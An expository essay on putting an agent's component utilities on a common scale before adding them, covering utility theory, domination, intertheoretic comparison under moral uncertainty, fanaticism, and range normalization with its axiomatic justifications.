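# Putting an agent's internal values on a common scale before adding them up

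## What is being added when an agent sums its values?

A common way for an agent that cares about several things to make a decision is to score every option once for each thing, add up the scores, and choose the option with the highest total. Economists use sums of this kind to combine the interests of different people, moral philosophers use them to combine rival ethical theories, and engineers use them to train software on more than one reward. The scores are utilities, which are numbers that represent preferences. Adding them is difficult because two utility functions, unlike feet and metres, come with no conversion rate. The preferences behind them don't determine how large the numbers should be. A normalization is a rule that sets the rate by picking one scaled version of each utility function.

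A component value is one of the several things an agent cares about. Each corresponds to the preferences over the options that the agent would have if it cared about nothing else. A component utility is a numerical function that represents those preferences, including preferences over gambles.

### What a utility function represents

At a minimum, a utility function records an order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers that rise from Amsterdam to Cardiff represent this ranking, so 1, 2, 3000 works as well as 1, 2, 3. Numbers that carry only an order are called ordinal utilities, and they are unsuitable for averaging or adding. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes with ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, and another to outcomes with 0 and 5.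 The first toss averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second toss's average to 5, which is now higher than the first's.

Preferences over gambles show the relative distances between options, which a preference order lacks. Frank Ramsey proposed the method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in 1944. We can offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets the lottery's expected utility, which is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

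The 0 and the 1 were free choices, however. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and each new number would be the old one multiplied by 4, plus 1. Changing a utility function u to a·u + b, where a is positive, is called a positive affine transformation. Because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, a gamble with expected utility E on the old numbers has a·E + b on the new ones. Whichever of two gambles came out higher before still does, so choices among gambles can't reveal which a and b someone has used. Once Amsterdam and Cardiff have their numbers, though, the traveller's choices among gambles fix the number of every other destination. Preferences over gambles therefore determine everything about a utility function except the position of its zero and the size of its unit.

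Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists exactly when the preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance (continuity). Whatever two gambles have in common does not affect the agent's choice between them (independence). In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence, so no utility function of this kind fits their choices. A component value whose preferences broke one of the conditions would have no component utility to rescale.

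The free choice of unit is harmless for an agent with a single utility function, since every version of the function leads to the same decisions, but it becomes a problem when there are two functions. Two travellers may rank the three cities alike and both be indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The same numbers then represent both travellers' preferences, even if the cities range from torment to bliss for one and from poor to slightly less poor for the other. Their preferences don't determine whether the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is larger for one traveller than for the other, and the same is true of two component values within one agent.

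### Constants cancel and multipliers do not

To add component utilities, an agent needs two further numbers for each of them. The unit is the amount of raw utility that counts as 1 after scaling. The weight sets how much the component value should count once the utilities share a scale. With weights w, units s and component utilities U, the total for an option x is

V(x) = w₁·U₁(x)/s₁ + w₂·U₂(x)/s₂ + …

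Suppose we apply a positive affine transformation to U₁ and hold everything else fixed. Adding a constant k to U₁ raises every option's total by the same amount, w₁·k/s₁, so the gaps between options and the choice don't change. Multiplying U₁ by 10 makes every gap in its term ten times as wide but leaves the gaps in the other terms unchanged, which can change the choice. For example, if option x beats y by 3 points on one component value and loses by 2 on another, with all weights and units equal to 1, x wins by 1 point. Multiplying the second component utility by 10 makes x lose by 17, although both component values still rank all options and gambles as before. Large numbers can therefore let one component value settle nearly every choice, which is known as domination.

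In the formula, each weight w and unit s affect the total only through the quotient w/s, so doubling a weight has the same effect as halving its unit. Multiplying all the quotients by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices, so only the ratios between the quotients matter. With two component values, the weights and units therefore affect the agent's choices only through a single ratio.

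Asking for equal weights without specifying the units therefore does not constrain an agent's behaviour. Equal weights with units of 10 and 1 lead to the same choices as weights of 1 and 10 with equal units, and an observer could not tell from those choices which description the designer had in mind. The distinction between weights and units is still worth keeping, because a weight can express a judgement of importance only after the units have put the utilities on a common scale.

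### Why a learning agent might have several values

Designers sometimes give an agent several rewards on purpose, but shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, offers a reason to expect several values even from a single source of reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their view that human values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke, grow stronger and generalize. They form a shard, a learned computation that steers behaviour towards friendship in the right circumstances. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* points out that the same might apply to AI, since developers often train it by reinforcement too. According to the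 overview *Shard Theory*, a full utility function over possible worlds is far too big for a brain to hold, so a few shards stand in for it, each one a term of the function. The overview models the larger shards as parties to a negotiation. If they negotiated perfectly, the agent would act much as if it were maximizing one blended utility function, within the limits of what it can compute. If they negotiated less well, it would act more like a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar.

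A blend of several terms needs a multiplier for each term, and the idea of perfect negotiation does not by itself supply the multipliers. A bargain more favourable to one shard corresponds to a larger multiplier on its term, so many different blends are compatible with perfect negotiation. It is also unclear which shards have a utility function. The overview describes the smallest ones as little more than triggers for a fixed sequence of behaviour, and such a trigger has no evident preferences over gambles. Only large shards, with some model of the world and some capacity to plan, look like good candidates for having a utility function. The overview lists findings about people that the theory does not explain well, including the way people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, and concludes that the programme will probably not succeed. The problem of units would remain even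 if the programme failed, since it arises for any agent that adds two component utilities, whatever process produced them.

### The same problem in moral philosophy

Much of the theory of normalization comes from work on how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is true. One prominent answer treats this like ordinary uncertainty. It multiplies an option's choiceworthiness according to each theory (the strength of the reasons for choosing it) by the credence, or degree of belief, that the theory deserves, then adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* applies this to a runaway trolley case in which an agent can save five people by killing one. The agent divides its credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. The verdict depends on whether a net loss of four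 lives is worse on the utilitarian's scale than breaking the prohibition is on the other theory's scale. Comparing how much is at stake according to different moral theories is called an intertheoretic comparison, and it is hard to see what would make such a comparison true.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, trace the difficulty to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a theory's ranking of options and lotteries meets the theorem's four conditions, a numerical function represents it, but that function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. In their example, an agent has a credence of one half in each of two theories. The first assigns 10, 9 and 0 to options A, B and C, and the second assigns 0, 90 and 100. If the agent averages these numbers as given, C wins with 50, just ahead of B with 49.5. Dividing the second theory's numbers by ten doesn't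 change the theory, but B then wins with 9, while A and C have 5 each.

According to MacAskill and his co-authors, prioritarianism has no single natural way of writing its numbers, so a defender of face value can't assume that every theory has one. Prioritarians give more weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are badly off. Their view can be described as utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse-off or with reduced concern for the better-off. Both descriptions fit the prioritarian ranking equally well, but they imply different exchange rates with utilitarianism.

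Comparisons between people have the same structure. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, call the problems of comparing across people and across theories "formally analogous". They observe that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. An agent with several values computes the same kind of sum, with component values in place of people or theories and weights in place of credences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies the problem to a learning agent whose reward is a credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness. If one theory's numbers are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets extra influence for no moral reason.

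Some philosophers, including Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, have held that the problem cannot be solved. They conclude that an agent must fall back on a view that needs no such comparisons, for instance by acting on the theory it finds most probable. This approach is less attractive for an agent with several values. Moral theories are rivals, so the agent can at least hope that its favourite is the true one. But the agent cares about all of its component values, and acting on one alone means giving up the rest.

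Those who want to keep the sum have tried three approaches. The first is to look for a good that rival moral theories value equally, such as a unit of welfare, and measure everything else against it. This also works for an agent's component values wherever two of them respond to the same good. The second is to start from the idea that every moral theory already places options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. For a learning agent, this depends partly on a question of fact, whether training leaves the learned values on a common scale. The third, statistical normalization, is to rescale each theory's numbers so that theories have equal influence, or influence in proportion to their credence. It needs only the functions, the weights and a set of options with some measure over them, so it applies to component values without changing the mathematics. Credences have one advantage over weights,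 which is that evidence and argument can bear on how probable a theory is, while it is less clear what would make a weight correct.

### Six options and one ratio

We can compare normalizations with a small example. A software assistant that carries out tasks has two learned values, finishing and caution, with equal weights. It has six options, two of which, d and f, are identical ways of idling.

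| Option | Finishing | Caution | Total, in points of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| b | 90 | 4 | 90 + 4r |
| c | 80 | 4 | 80 + 4r |
| d | 0 | 4 | 4r |
| e | 0 | 10 | 10r |
| f | 0 | 4 | 4r |

The last column comes from the formula for V. With equal weights, each option's total is its finishing score divided by the unit of finishing, plus its caution score divided by the unit of caution. Multiplying every total by the unit of finishing keeps the options in the same order and gives finishing + r × caution, where r is the unit of finishing divided by the unit of caution. One point of caution is therefore worth r points of finishing.

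Options c, d and f can never win, because b has as much caution as any of them and more finishing. That leaves a, b and e. Option a beats b when 100 is greater than 90 + 4r, that is, when r is below 2.5. Option b beats e when 90 + 4r is greater than 10r, that is, when r is below 15. So a wins when r is below 2.5, b wins between 2.5 and 15, and e wins above 15, with ties at the two thresholds.

Adding the raw numbers is the same as setting r to 1. Option a then wins with 100 points to b's 94, and the assistant acts as it would if it had no caution at all. At r = 5, b wins with 110 points to a's 100. At r = 20, e wins with 200 points to b's 170, and the assistant does nothing towards the task. Putting twice as much weight on caution would lower the thresholds to 1.25 and 7.5.

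The thresholds of 2.5 and 15 depend on how the values are scored. If finishing were rescaled to run from 0 to 1000, they would become 25 and 150. A rule that sets the unit of finishing in proportion to the size of the finishing scores would then give a unit ten times as large, so r would also be ten times as large and the assistant would make the same choice. Adding raw numbers is not a normalization because it fixes the unit at 1 regardless of the scores, so rescaling them can change the choice. Every normalization in effect sets a value for r, and two normalizations that set different values still lead to the same choice here if both values fall on the same side of each threshold.

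## How can one value come to decide everything?

When the software assistant adds raw scores, finishing determines its choice because finishing scores differ by up to 100 points between options, while caution scores differ by at most 10. A total mostly follows whichever of its terms varies most. If the gap in variation is large enough, the value whose scores vary less affects only choices between options that tie on the other value.

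### How spread becomes influence

We can measure a component value's influence by the correlation, across the options, between its utility and the total. A correlation of 1 means that the total rises in a straight line with the utility, and −1 means that it falls in a straight line. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the i-th term in the sum, which is a measure of how far its scores typically lie from their average, and let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between terms i and j. A term's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other terms. Dividing by the standard deviations of the term and of the total gives

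correlation of term i with the total = (σᵢ + the sum of ρᵢⱼ·σⱼ over the other terms) / σ of the total

A component utility can correlate strongly with the total because it varies widely itself, or because it correlates with other utilities that vary widely.

In the six-option example at r = 1, finishing has a standard deviation of 45.37, caution has 2.93 and the total has 43.63. The correlation between finishing and caution is −0.615, since the options that finish most are the least cautious. Finishing's correlation with the total is (45.37 − 0.615 × 2.93) / 43.63, or about 0.999. Caution's is (2.93 − 0.615 × 45.37) / 43.63, or about −0.57, so the options with high totals tend to be the incautious ones. If the assistant ignored caution, the total would be the finishing score, and caution's correlation with it would be −0.615. Including caution at equal weight changes that correlation only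 to −0.57.

One value can dominate the total even when the values don't conflict. If finishing and caution kept their current spreads but were uncorrelated, finishing would have a correlation of 0.998 with the total and caution 0.06. When K uncorrelated terms have equal spreads, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the total (about 0.71 for two terms). *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves this for language models trained on several rewards. In a worked example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), also about such training, one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the variance of the sum, although it is only weakly correlated with the other two.

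*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) found a similar mismatch between weights and influence in published indices that combine several statistics into one score. It examined six, including the Human Development Index and two league tables of universities. For each statistic it calculated the correlation ratio, which is the share of the index's variance that can be predicted from that statistic, whether the relationship is straight or curved. In many cases this share differed greatly from the importance the index's developers had declared. Because the statistics were correlated, there was often no set of non-negative weights that would have given them the declared importance.

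However, a value can have some influence over the choice even when its correlation with the total is negative, because correlation depends on all the options and the choice depends only on which one has the highest total. At r = 5, caution makes the assistant choose b instead of a, yet its correlation with the total is still −0.35. The correlation doesn't reach zero until r is about 9.5.

### When the other values can only break ties

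One value controls the ranking completely if even its smallest difference between options outweighs all the other values combined. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two options on that value's scaled and weighted utility. Let R be the sum of the ranges of all the other scaled and weighted utilities, where a range is the best score minus the worst. If option x beats option y on the first utility, it leads by at least δ, and the other utilities together can favour y by at most R. So if δ is greater than R, x has the higher total whatever the other scores are. The other values then matter only where the first one ties, just as second letters affect the order of words in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same.

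In the assistant's case, the smallest difference in finishing is 10 points and the range of caution is 10r, so the condition holds when r is below 1. Raw scores (r = 1) don't meet it, but they still produce a dictionary ordering of a, b, c, then e ahead of d and f, which tie with e on finishing. This is possible because the condition covers a worst case that doesn't occur here, in which two options 10 points apart on finishing are also as far apart as possible on caution. Options a and b are 10 points apart on finishing but only 4 apart on caution, so caution can only break ties until r reaches 2.5. At the other extreme, caution's smallest difference is 4r and finishing's range is 100, so finishing can only break ties when r is above 25.

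Whether one value decides everything also depends on which options are available. At r = 1, a new option with 97 points of finishing and 4 of caution would beat a by 101 to 100. Gambles can have the same effect, because we can adjust the probabilities to make two options differ as little as we like on finishing. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of a and a 99% chance of d has an expected score of 1 on finishing and 3.96 on caution. Option e scores 0 and 10, so it wins by 10 to 4.96 despite being worse on finishing. Even when one value's numbers are very large, the other values still decide some choices, though fewer as those numbers grow.

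### Small credences and large stakes

When an agent adds up moral theories, a theory in which it has little credence can still decide the choice, because the sum multiplies each theory's credence by its stakes, and the stakes can be large enough to make up for the low credence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives an example with two options. On a moderate theory, the first option is worth 10 and the second 5. On a second theory, the first is worth 5 and the second 1,000,000. An agent with a credence of 0.99999 in the moderate theory and 0.00001 in the other gets an expected value of about 10 for the first option and 15 for the second, so it chooses the option that it is almost certain is worse. It would choose the first option only if its credence in the second theory were below 0.000005. Baker calls a decision theory fanatical if it lets improbable but enormous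 payoffs dominate choices in this way.

In population ethics, the stakes can grow with the size of the population. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds a third theory, exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population. In the essay's example, an agent in an otherwise empty universe can create one person, a thousand or ten thousand. The table shows this case with illustrative levels of wellbeing.

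| Option | Average | Total | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person at wellbeing 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 people at wellbeing 1 | 1 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 people at wellbeing 0.05 | 0.05 | 500 | about 10³⁰⁰⁹ |

Suppose the agent has 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism. Creating one person has an expected value of 10 and creating a thousand has 10.99, so the theory with 1% credence determines the choice. If the agent also gives exponential utilitarianism a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected value of creating ten thousand people rises to about 10²⁹⁰⁹, and the agent chooses that option even though both other theories rank it below creating a thousand. The agent would avoid this only if its credence in exponential utilitarianism were below about 6 in 10³⁰⁰⁹.

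The first two columns agree about the one-person world because the average and the total are the same there. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this choice of scale favours total utilitarianism. Real decisions affect a world of billions, where the stakes on this scale are huge for total utilitarianism and tiny for average utilitarianism. If the theories are instead scaled to agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism prevails in nearly every real decision, even for an agent with much more credence in total utilitarianism.

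Their example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population shows how much depends on this choice. Let n be the current population and a its average wellbeing. The average falls by a/2, while the total rises from n·a to 2n·a, a gain of n·a. To make the theories agree about worlds of N people, we divide total utilitarianism's numbers by N. Its gain is then 2n/N times average utilitarianism's loss. With 8 billion people and N = 1, the gain is 16 billion times the loss, so a credence in total utilitarianism of more than about one in 16 billion justifies the change. With N = 10¹⁰⁰, the gain is about 10⁻⁹⁰ times the loss. If we have equal credence in the two theories, they balance only when N is 16 billion, and that number would change with the proposal.

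Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also describe an agent who has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a nearly absolute ban on lying, which permits a lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural way to compare the theories is to assume that a life has the same value in both and that the second adds a very strong reason against lying. A lie that saves k lives then has an expected value of k − 0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰, or k − 10⁹⁴, compared with zero for not lying. The agent's near-certainty that the ban is mistaken lowers the number of lives needed to justify a lie only from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10⁹⁴, so the agent still must not lie even to save everyone on Earth. Utilitarianism affects the choice only between options that involve the same amount of lying, as the tie-breaker condition implies.

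### Unbounded utilities

In these examples a suitable unit would restore the balance, since every number is finite. But some plausible theories have utility functions that are not bounded, meaning their values don't all lie between two finite limits. According to total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. The philosopher Bradley Monton, whom Baker quotes, defends this with the example of a decision that could benefit orphans. He argues that one more orphan's wellbeing matters just as much as that of each orphan already counted. An unbounded utility function has an infinite range, which stays infinite when divided by any finite unit. An infinite unit would shrink every finite difference to zero, which removes the value from the sum.

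Scaling by variance works for more theories than scaling by range. MacAskill and colleagues note that it can handle many unbounded theories, given a measure that assigns probabilities to the options. Suppose that option n has probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If its utility is n, the range is infinite but the variance is only 2, because the extreme options are so improbable. If its utility is 1.5ⁿ, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. If its utility is 2ⁿ, even the mean is infinite. A finite variance gives us a usable unit, but it does not limit the stakes of any particular decision. In the first case, after we divide by the standard deviation of √2, the options' utilities still have no upper limit, so a choice between two of them can outweigh every other value.

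A single outcome with infinite utility causes worse trouble. In an example that MacAskill and colleagues call Doug's Lie, Doug can save ten lives by lying. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a small credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If that theory treats a lie as infinitely bad, the expected value of lying is minus infinity, however small his credence. The philosopher Jacob Ross considered accepting this result. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Doug should also have some credence in a theory that makes failing to save the lives infinitely wrong. With infinities for and against each option, the expected values are undefined. Doug can't avoid the problem by giving such theories zero credence, because then no evidence could ever change his mind. Baker considers replacing ordinary infinity with surreal numbers, an extended number system in which an infinite quantity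 minus itself is zero. The expected values are then defined, but an infinite stake multiplied by any ordinary positive credence is still larger than every finite stake.

Doug's result also depends on which value is assumed to be the same in both theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that it could be the badness of a lie instead of the value of a life. Under the absolute ban, saving a life would then have only infinitesimal value, enough to break ties between options with equal numbers of lies, and Doug should lie. They find this comparison less natural but suggest that Doug split his credence in utilitarianism between a version matched on the value of a life and one matched on the badness of a lie. On their figures, he should lie if his credence in the version matched on lying is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in the ban.

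The standard remedy is to bound the utilities, but Baker argues that an agent who is unsure about morality can't bound every moral theory, because it can't rule out the unbounded ones. The agent could instead pass all the scores through a bounded function before adding them. Baker uses 100·tanh(x/100), an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −100 and 100. In the example with a payoff of 1,000,000, the function reduces that payoff to 100. The first option then has an expected value of about 9.97 and the second about 5, so the agent follows the moderate theory.

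This remedy changes preferences over gambles as well as the unit, because the curve is not a positive affine transformation. Before the curve is applied, a certain 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 have the same expected score. Afterward, the certain option scores about 46 and the gamble 38. Baker interprets the curve as risk aversion, and points out that someone unsure about morality may be equally unsure whether this much risk aversion is appropriate.

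Bounding can also hide real differences in stakes. In another of Baker's examples, the first option is worth 100,000 on the first theory and nothing on the second, while the second option is worth nothing on the first theory and 10,000 on the second. With credences of 0.49 and 0.51, the first option has an expected value of 49,000 and the second 5,100. After bounding, both payoffs are about 100, so the second option comes out ahead, 51 to 49. A different curve would fix this example, but the same problem would arise for payoffs close to that curve's limit. MacAskill and colleagues add that bounded theories can make the value of a decision depend oddly on the past. If the world already contains so much good that it is close to the upper limit, further good counts for almost nothing.

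### Can one be unfair to a theory?

Not everyone agrees that a high-stakes theory has too much influence when it determines the result. MacAskill and colleagues credit the philosopher Andrew Sepielli with the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. We can have too little credence in Kantianism, but we can't be unfair to it. If little is at stake according to a theory, its numbers ought to be small. One of Baker's examples makes this look reasonable. An agent has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and could avoid a slightly awkward moment by lying. Telling the truth is worth 10 according to Kantian ethics and 1 according to utilitarianism, while lying is worth −100 and 2 respectively. Weighted by credence, telling the truth scores 4 and lying scores −32. It seems right that a serious wrong should outweigh a trivial benefit, even when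 the agent thinks the act is probably not wrong.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors defend equal say, the requirement that theories with equal credence have equal influence, which they later make precise in more than one way. They disagree among themselves about whether it bears on how theories really compare. But they argue that an agent may have reason to rescale theories even if the stakes really are higher according to one of them, because otherwise a theory with a tiny credence could determine almost everything the agent does, as the ban on lying does. MacAskill and colleagues add that where there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes no sense to object that the stakes are higher according to one of them.

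The argument about tiny credences does not justify giving two views equal influence when their credences are equal. Baker imagines an agent with a credence of one half in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty, and one half in Dudeism, a religion modelled on a film character, which teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, the agent should spend far more time and money on helping others than on bowling and drinking. Equal say would give the two views the same influence, because normalization removes the difference in stakes along with the arbitrary difference in units.

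Whether the objection applies to component values depends on where the large numbers come from. If a point of finishing matters as much to the assistant as a point of caution, then most decisions involve higher stakes for finishing, and it isn't a mistake to let finishing decide them. But if the numbers differ only because a designer happened to score finishing out of 100 and caution out of 10, the difference doesn't reflect what matters to the assistant, and correcting for it removes no information about the stakes.

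## What does giving every value the same range achieve?

Range normalization sets each component value's unit equal to the gap between its best and worst scores, so that every component utility covers the same distance after scaling. With the worst option at 0 and the best at 1, the formula is

U′(x) = (U(x) − min U) / (max U − min U)

where the minimum and maximum run over some set of options. A positive affine transformation of U cancels out of the fraction, so every version of a utility function gives the same U′. A value that is indifferent between all the options has a range of zero. We can leave it out, since it could not affect the choice anyway.

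An option's scaled score on a value is a probability. A gamble with that chance of the value's best option, and otherwise its worst, would be exactly as good as the option itself, as with Bangkok in the traveller's example. In the six-option example, option b's 4 points of caution become 0.4, so on caution b is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best option and a 60% chance of the worst. An agent that weights its values equally will therefore accept a chance one percentage point higher of getting one value's worst option instead of its best, in exchange for a chance one percentage point higher of getting another value's best option instead of its worst.

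Finishing has a range of 100 and caution a range of 10, so r is 10. Option b wins with 130 points, while a and e tie at 100. Each of those two is best on one value and worst on the other, so its scaled scores add up to 1. Any option whose scaled scores add up to more than 1 beats them, and b's add up to 1.3 (0.9 + 0.4).

### The zero-one rule for people

Economists call this normalization the zero-one rule and have discussed it mainly as a way to compare different people's utilities. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that Kenneth Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, and that economists have criticized it almost as often as they have used it. Its advocates usually defend it on grounds of fairness, arguing that society should count people's best outcomes equally even if some people enjoy theirs more. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 with the case of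 a rich person and a poor person who face small gambles over a dollar. If winning the dollar is the best outcome for both, the rule counts it equally for both.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the rule without appealing to fairness. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman 1995) starts from the theory that a person's wellbeing is how far the world satisfies their preferences. If utility only marks a position in a preference ranking, he argues, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied. Suppose Jill's bottom were lower than Ira's. Jill's preferences could then change to match Ira's while she stayed at the bottom. She would now be level with Ira, whose position hasn't changed, so she would be better off even though her preferences were no better satisfied than before. The same reasoning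 applies at the top, and if the utilities are bounded, the two ends fix every utility in between.

But Hausman did not recommend the rule. He thought that people at the same point in their preference rankings are often not equally well off, so he concluded that wellbeing can't be the satisfaction of preferences. Ruth Weintraub (1996), in a critical note with the same title, replied that his arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that his standard for rejecting a theory of wellbeing would also count against other plausible theories.

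His argument applies better to component values than to people, because a person has feelings and a life that a preference ranking may leave out, while a component value, as defined here, consists only of preferences. But the argument only shows that two values at the top of their rankings are equally satisfied. To justify adding the scaled utilities with equal weights, we also need the premise that equal satisfaction should count equally. A person who cares much more about their children than about tidiness would reject that premise.

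### Lockhart's principle and the charge of arbitrariness

The philosopher Ted Lockhart applied range normalization to moral uncertainty in 2000 with his principle of equity among moral theories. In any situation, the best available act has the same degree of rightness under every theory, and so does the worst available act. If a theory ranks all the acts equally, they all count as maximally right.

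Because Lockhart rescales the theories for each decision, differences in stakes disappear when there are only two options. If two theories disagree, each theory's preferred option scores 1 on that theory and the other scores 0. An option's expected score is then the credence in the theory that favours it, so the agent always follows the more probable theory. The agent from Baker's example, who has a credence of two thirds in utilitarianism and one third in Kantian ethics, would lie to avoid a slightly awkward moment, since lying scores 2/3 and telling the truth 1/3. In a 2006 review of Lockhart's book, Andrew Sepielli objects that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake.

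Hausman's version avoids this problem because it uses a person's full ranking of everything they have conceived of, not just the options in front of them. A lie can then take up a large part of one theory's range and a tiny part of another's. But in *Moral Uncertainty and the Principle of Equity Among Moral Theories*, Sepielli (2013) objects that the choice of the maximum and minimum is arbitrary in both versions. He asks why we shouldn't equalize the gap between the mean and the maximum instead. Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in 1970, noting that it would be just as symmetrical to set everyone's worst option to 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1.

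In the six-option example, these alternatives give nearly the same result as range normalization. Sen's rule gives an r of about 10.4 and Sepielli's about 9.7, and b wins under both. They differ more from range normalization when a value's scores are lopsided. Suppose one value scores five options 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and a second value scores them in exactly the opposite way, as 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both have a range of 10, but Sen's rule divides the first by 40 and the second by 10, so the second has four times as much influence. Sepielli's rule has the opposite bias. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects both rules for this reason.

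Its appendix also gives a rationale for range normalization. Suppose we make all of a utility function's scores equal while keeping the largest change to any score as small as possible. The size of that largest change measures how far the function is from complete indifference, and it is always half the range. For finishing, it is 50, because we could move every score to 50. Range normalization therefore puts every utility function at the same distance from indifference. Other measures of distance support other rules, including variance normalization, so the charge of arbitrariness now applies to the choice of measure.

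### Which axioms do the work?

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) answered the charge differently in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They listed conditions that any method of combining preferences should meet, and proved that only one method meets them all. That method, which they call relative utilitarianism, scales everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and then adds. They started with the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. That condition rules out using the strength of preferences, because we can only tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another by bringing in further options. Dhillon and Mertens removed the part of it that excludes strength of preference, and weakened some of the other conditions.

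*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler proof from closely related axioms, making it easier to see what each axiom contributes. The proof starts from a theorem of John Harsanyi's, which assumes that individuals and society all have preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The theorem also assumes the Pareto axiom, under which society prefers one gamble to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that society's utility is a sum of individual utilities with positive weights. We can write each individual utility on a scale from 0 to 1, but the weights could still be any positive numbers. Each further axiom reduces what the weights can depend on.

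| Axioms | What a person's weight can depend on |
|---|---|
| Pareto | Everyone's preferences |
| Pareto and separability | That person's own preferences, and who the person is |
| Pareto, separability and invariance | Only who the person is |
| Pareto, separability, invariance and anonymity | Nothing, so all weights are equal |

Separability requires the trade-off between two people to depend only on those two people's preferences. It rules out, for example, giving someone extra weight because their preferences are unusual. Anonymity requires the method to treat people symmetrically.

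Invariance concerns redundant options, which are options that everyone finds equivalent to the same gamble over other options. In the assistant's case, c is redundant because it has the same expected scores, 80 on finishing and 4 on caution, as a gamble with an 8/9 chance of b and a 1/9 chance of d. The axiom says that if one person's view of a redundant option changes and the option is still redundant afterwards, the trade-offs between people stay the same. Dhillon and Mertens defended their version by pointing out that such a change doesn't affect which combinations of expected utilities society can achieve.

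The axiom implies that a person's weight is the same for almost any preferences they might have. We can turn almost any set of preferences into any other by moving one option at a time, while some other option stays at the top of the scale and another stays at the bottom. By separability, a person's weight doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences, so at each step we can choose the other people's preferences to make the moving option redundant. By invariance, the weight doesn't change at that step, so it is the same at the end of the chain as at the beginning.

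Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, suggests that if one axiom makes people's utilities comparable, it is anonymity, since it forbids scaling different people's utilities differently. (Börgers and Choo found errors in the published version of her theorem.) But anonymity doesn't explain why the common scale should be the range. The axiom that singles out the range is invariance. Variance normalization, which divides each 0-to-1 utility by its own standard deviation, also satisfies Pareto, separability and anonymity. The standard deviation depends only on that person's preferences, and in the same way for everyone. But variance normalization violates invariance, because moving an option in the middle changes the standard deviation.

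For component values, anonymity corresponds to equal weights. An agent that wants unequal weights can drop anonymity, and the remaining axioms still lead to a sum of 0-to-1 utilities with fixed weights. Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover an assistant with two values and six options.

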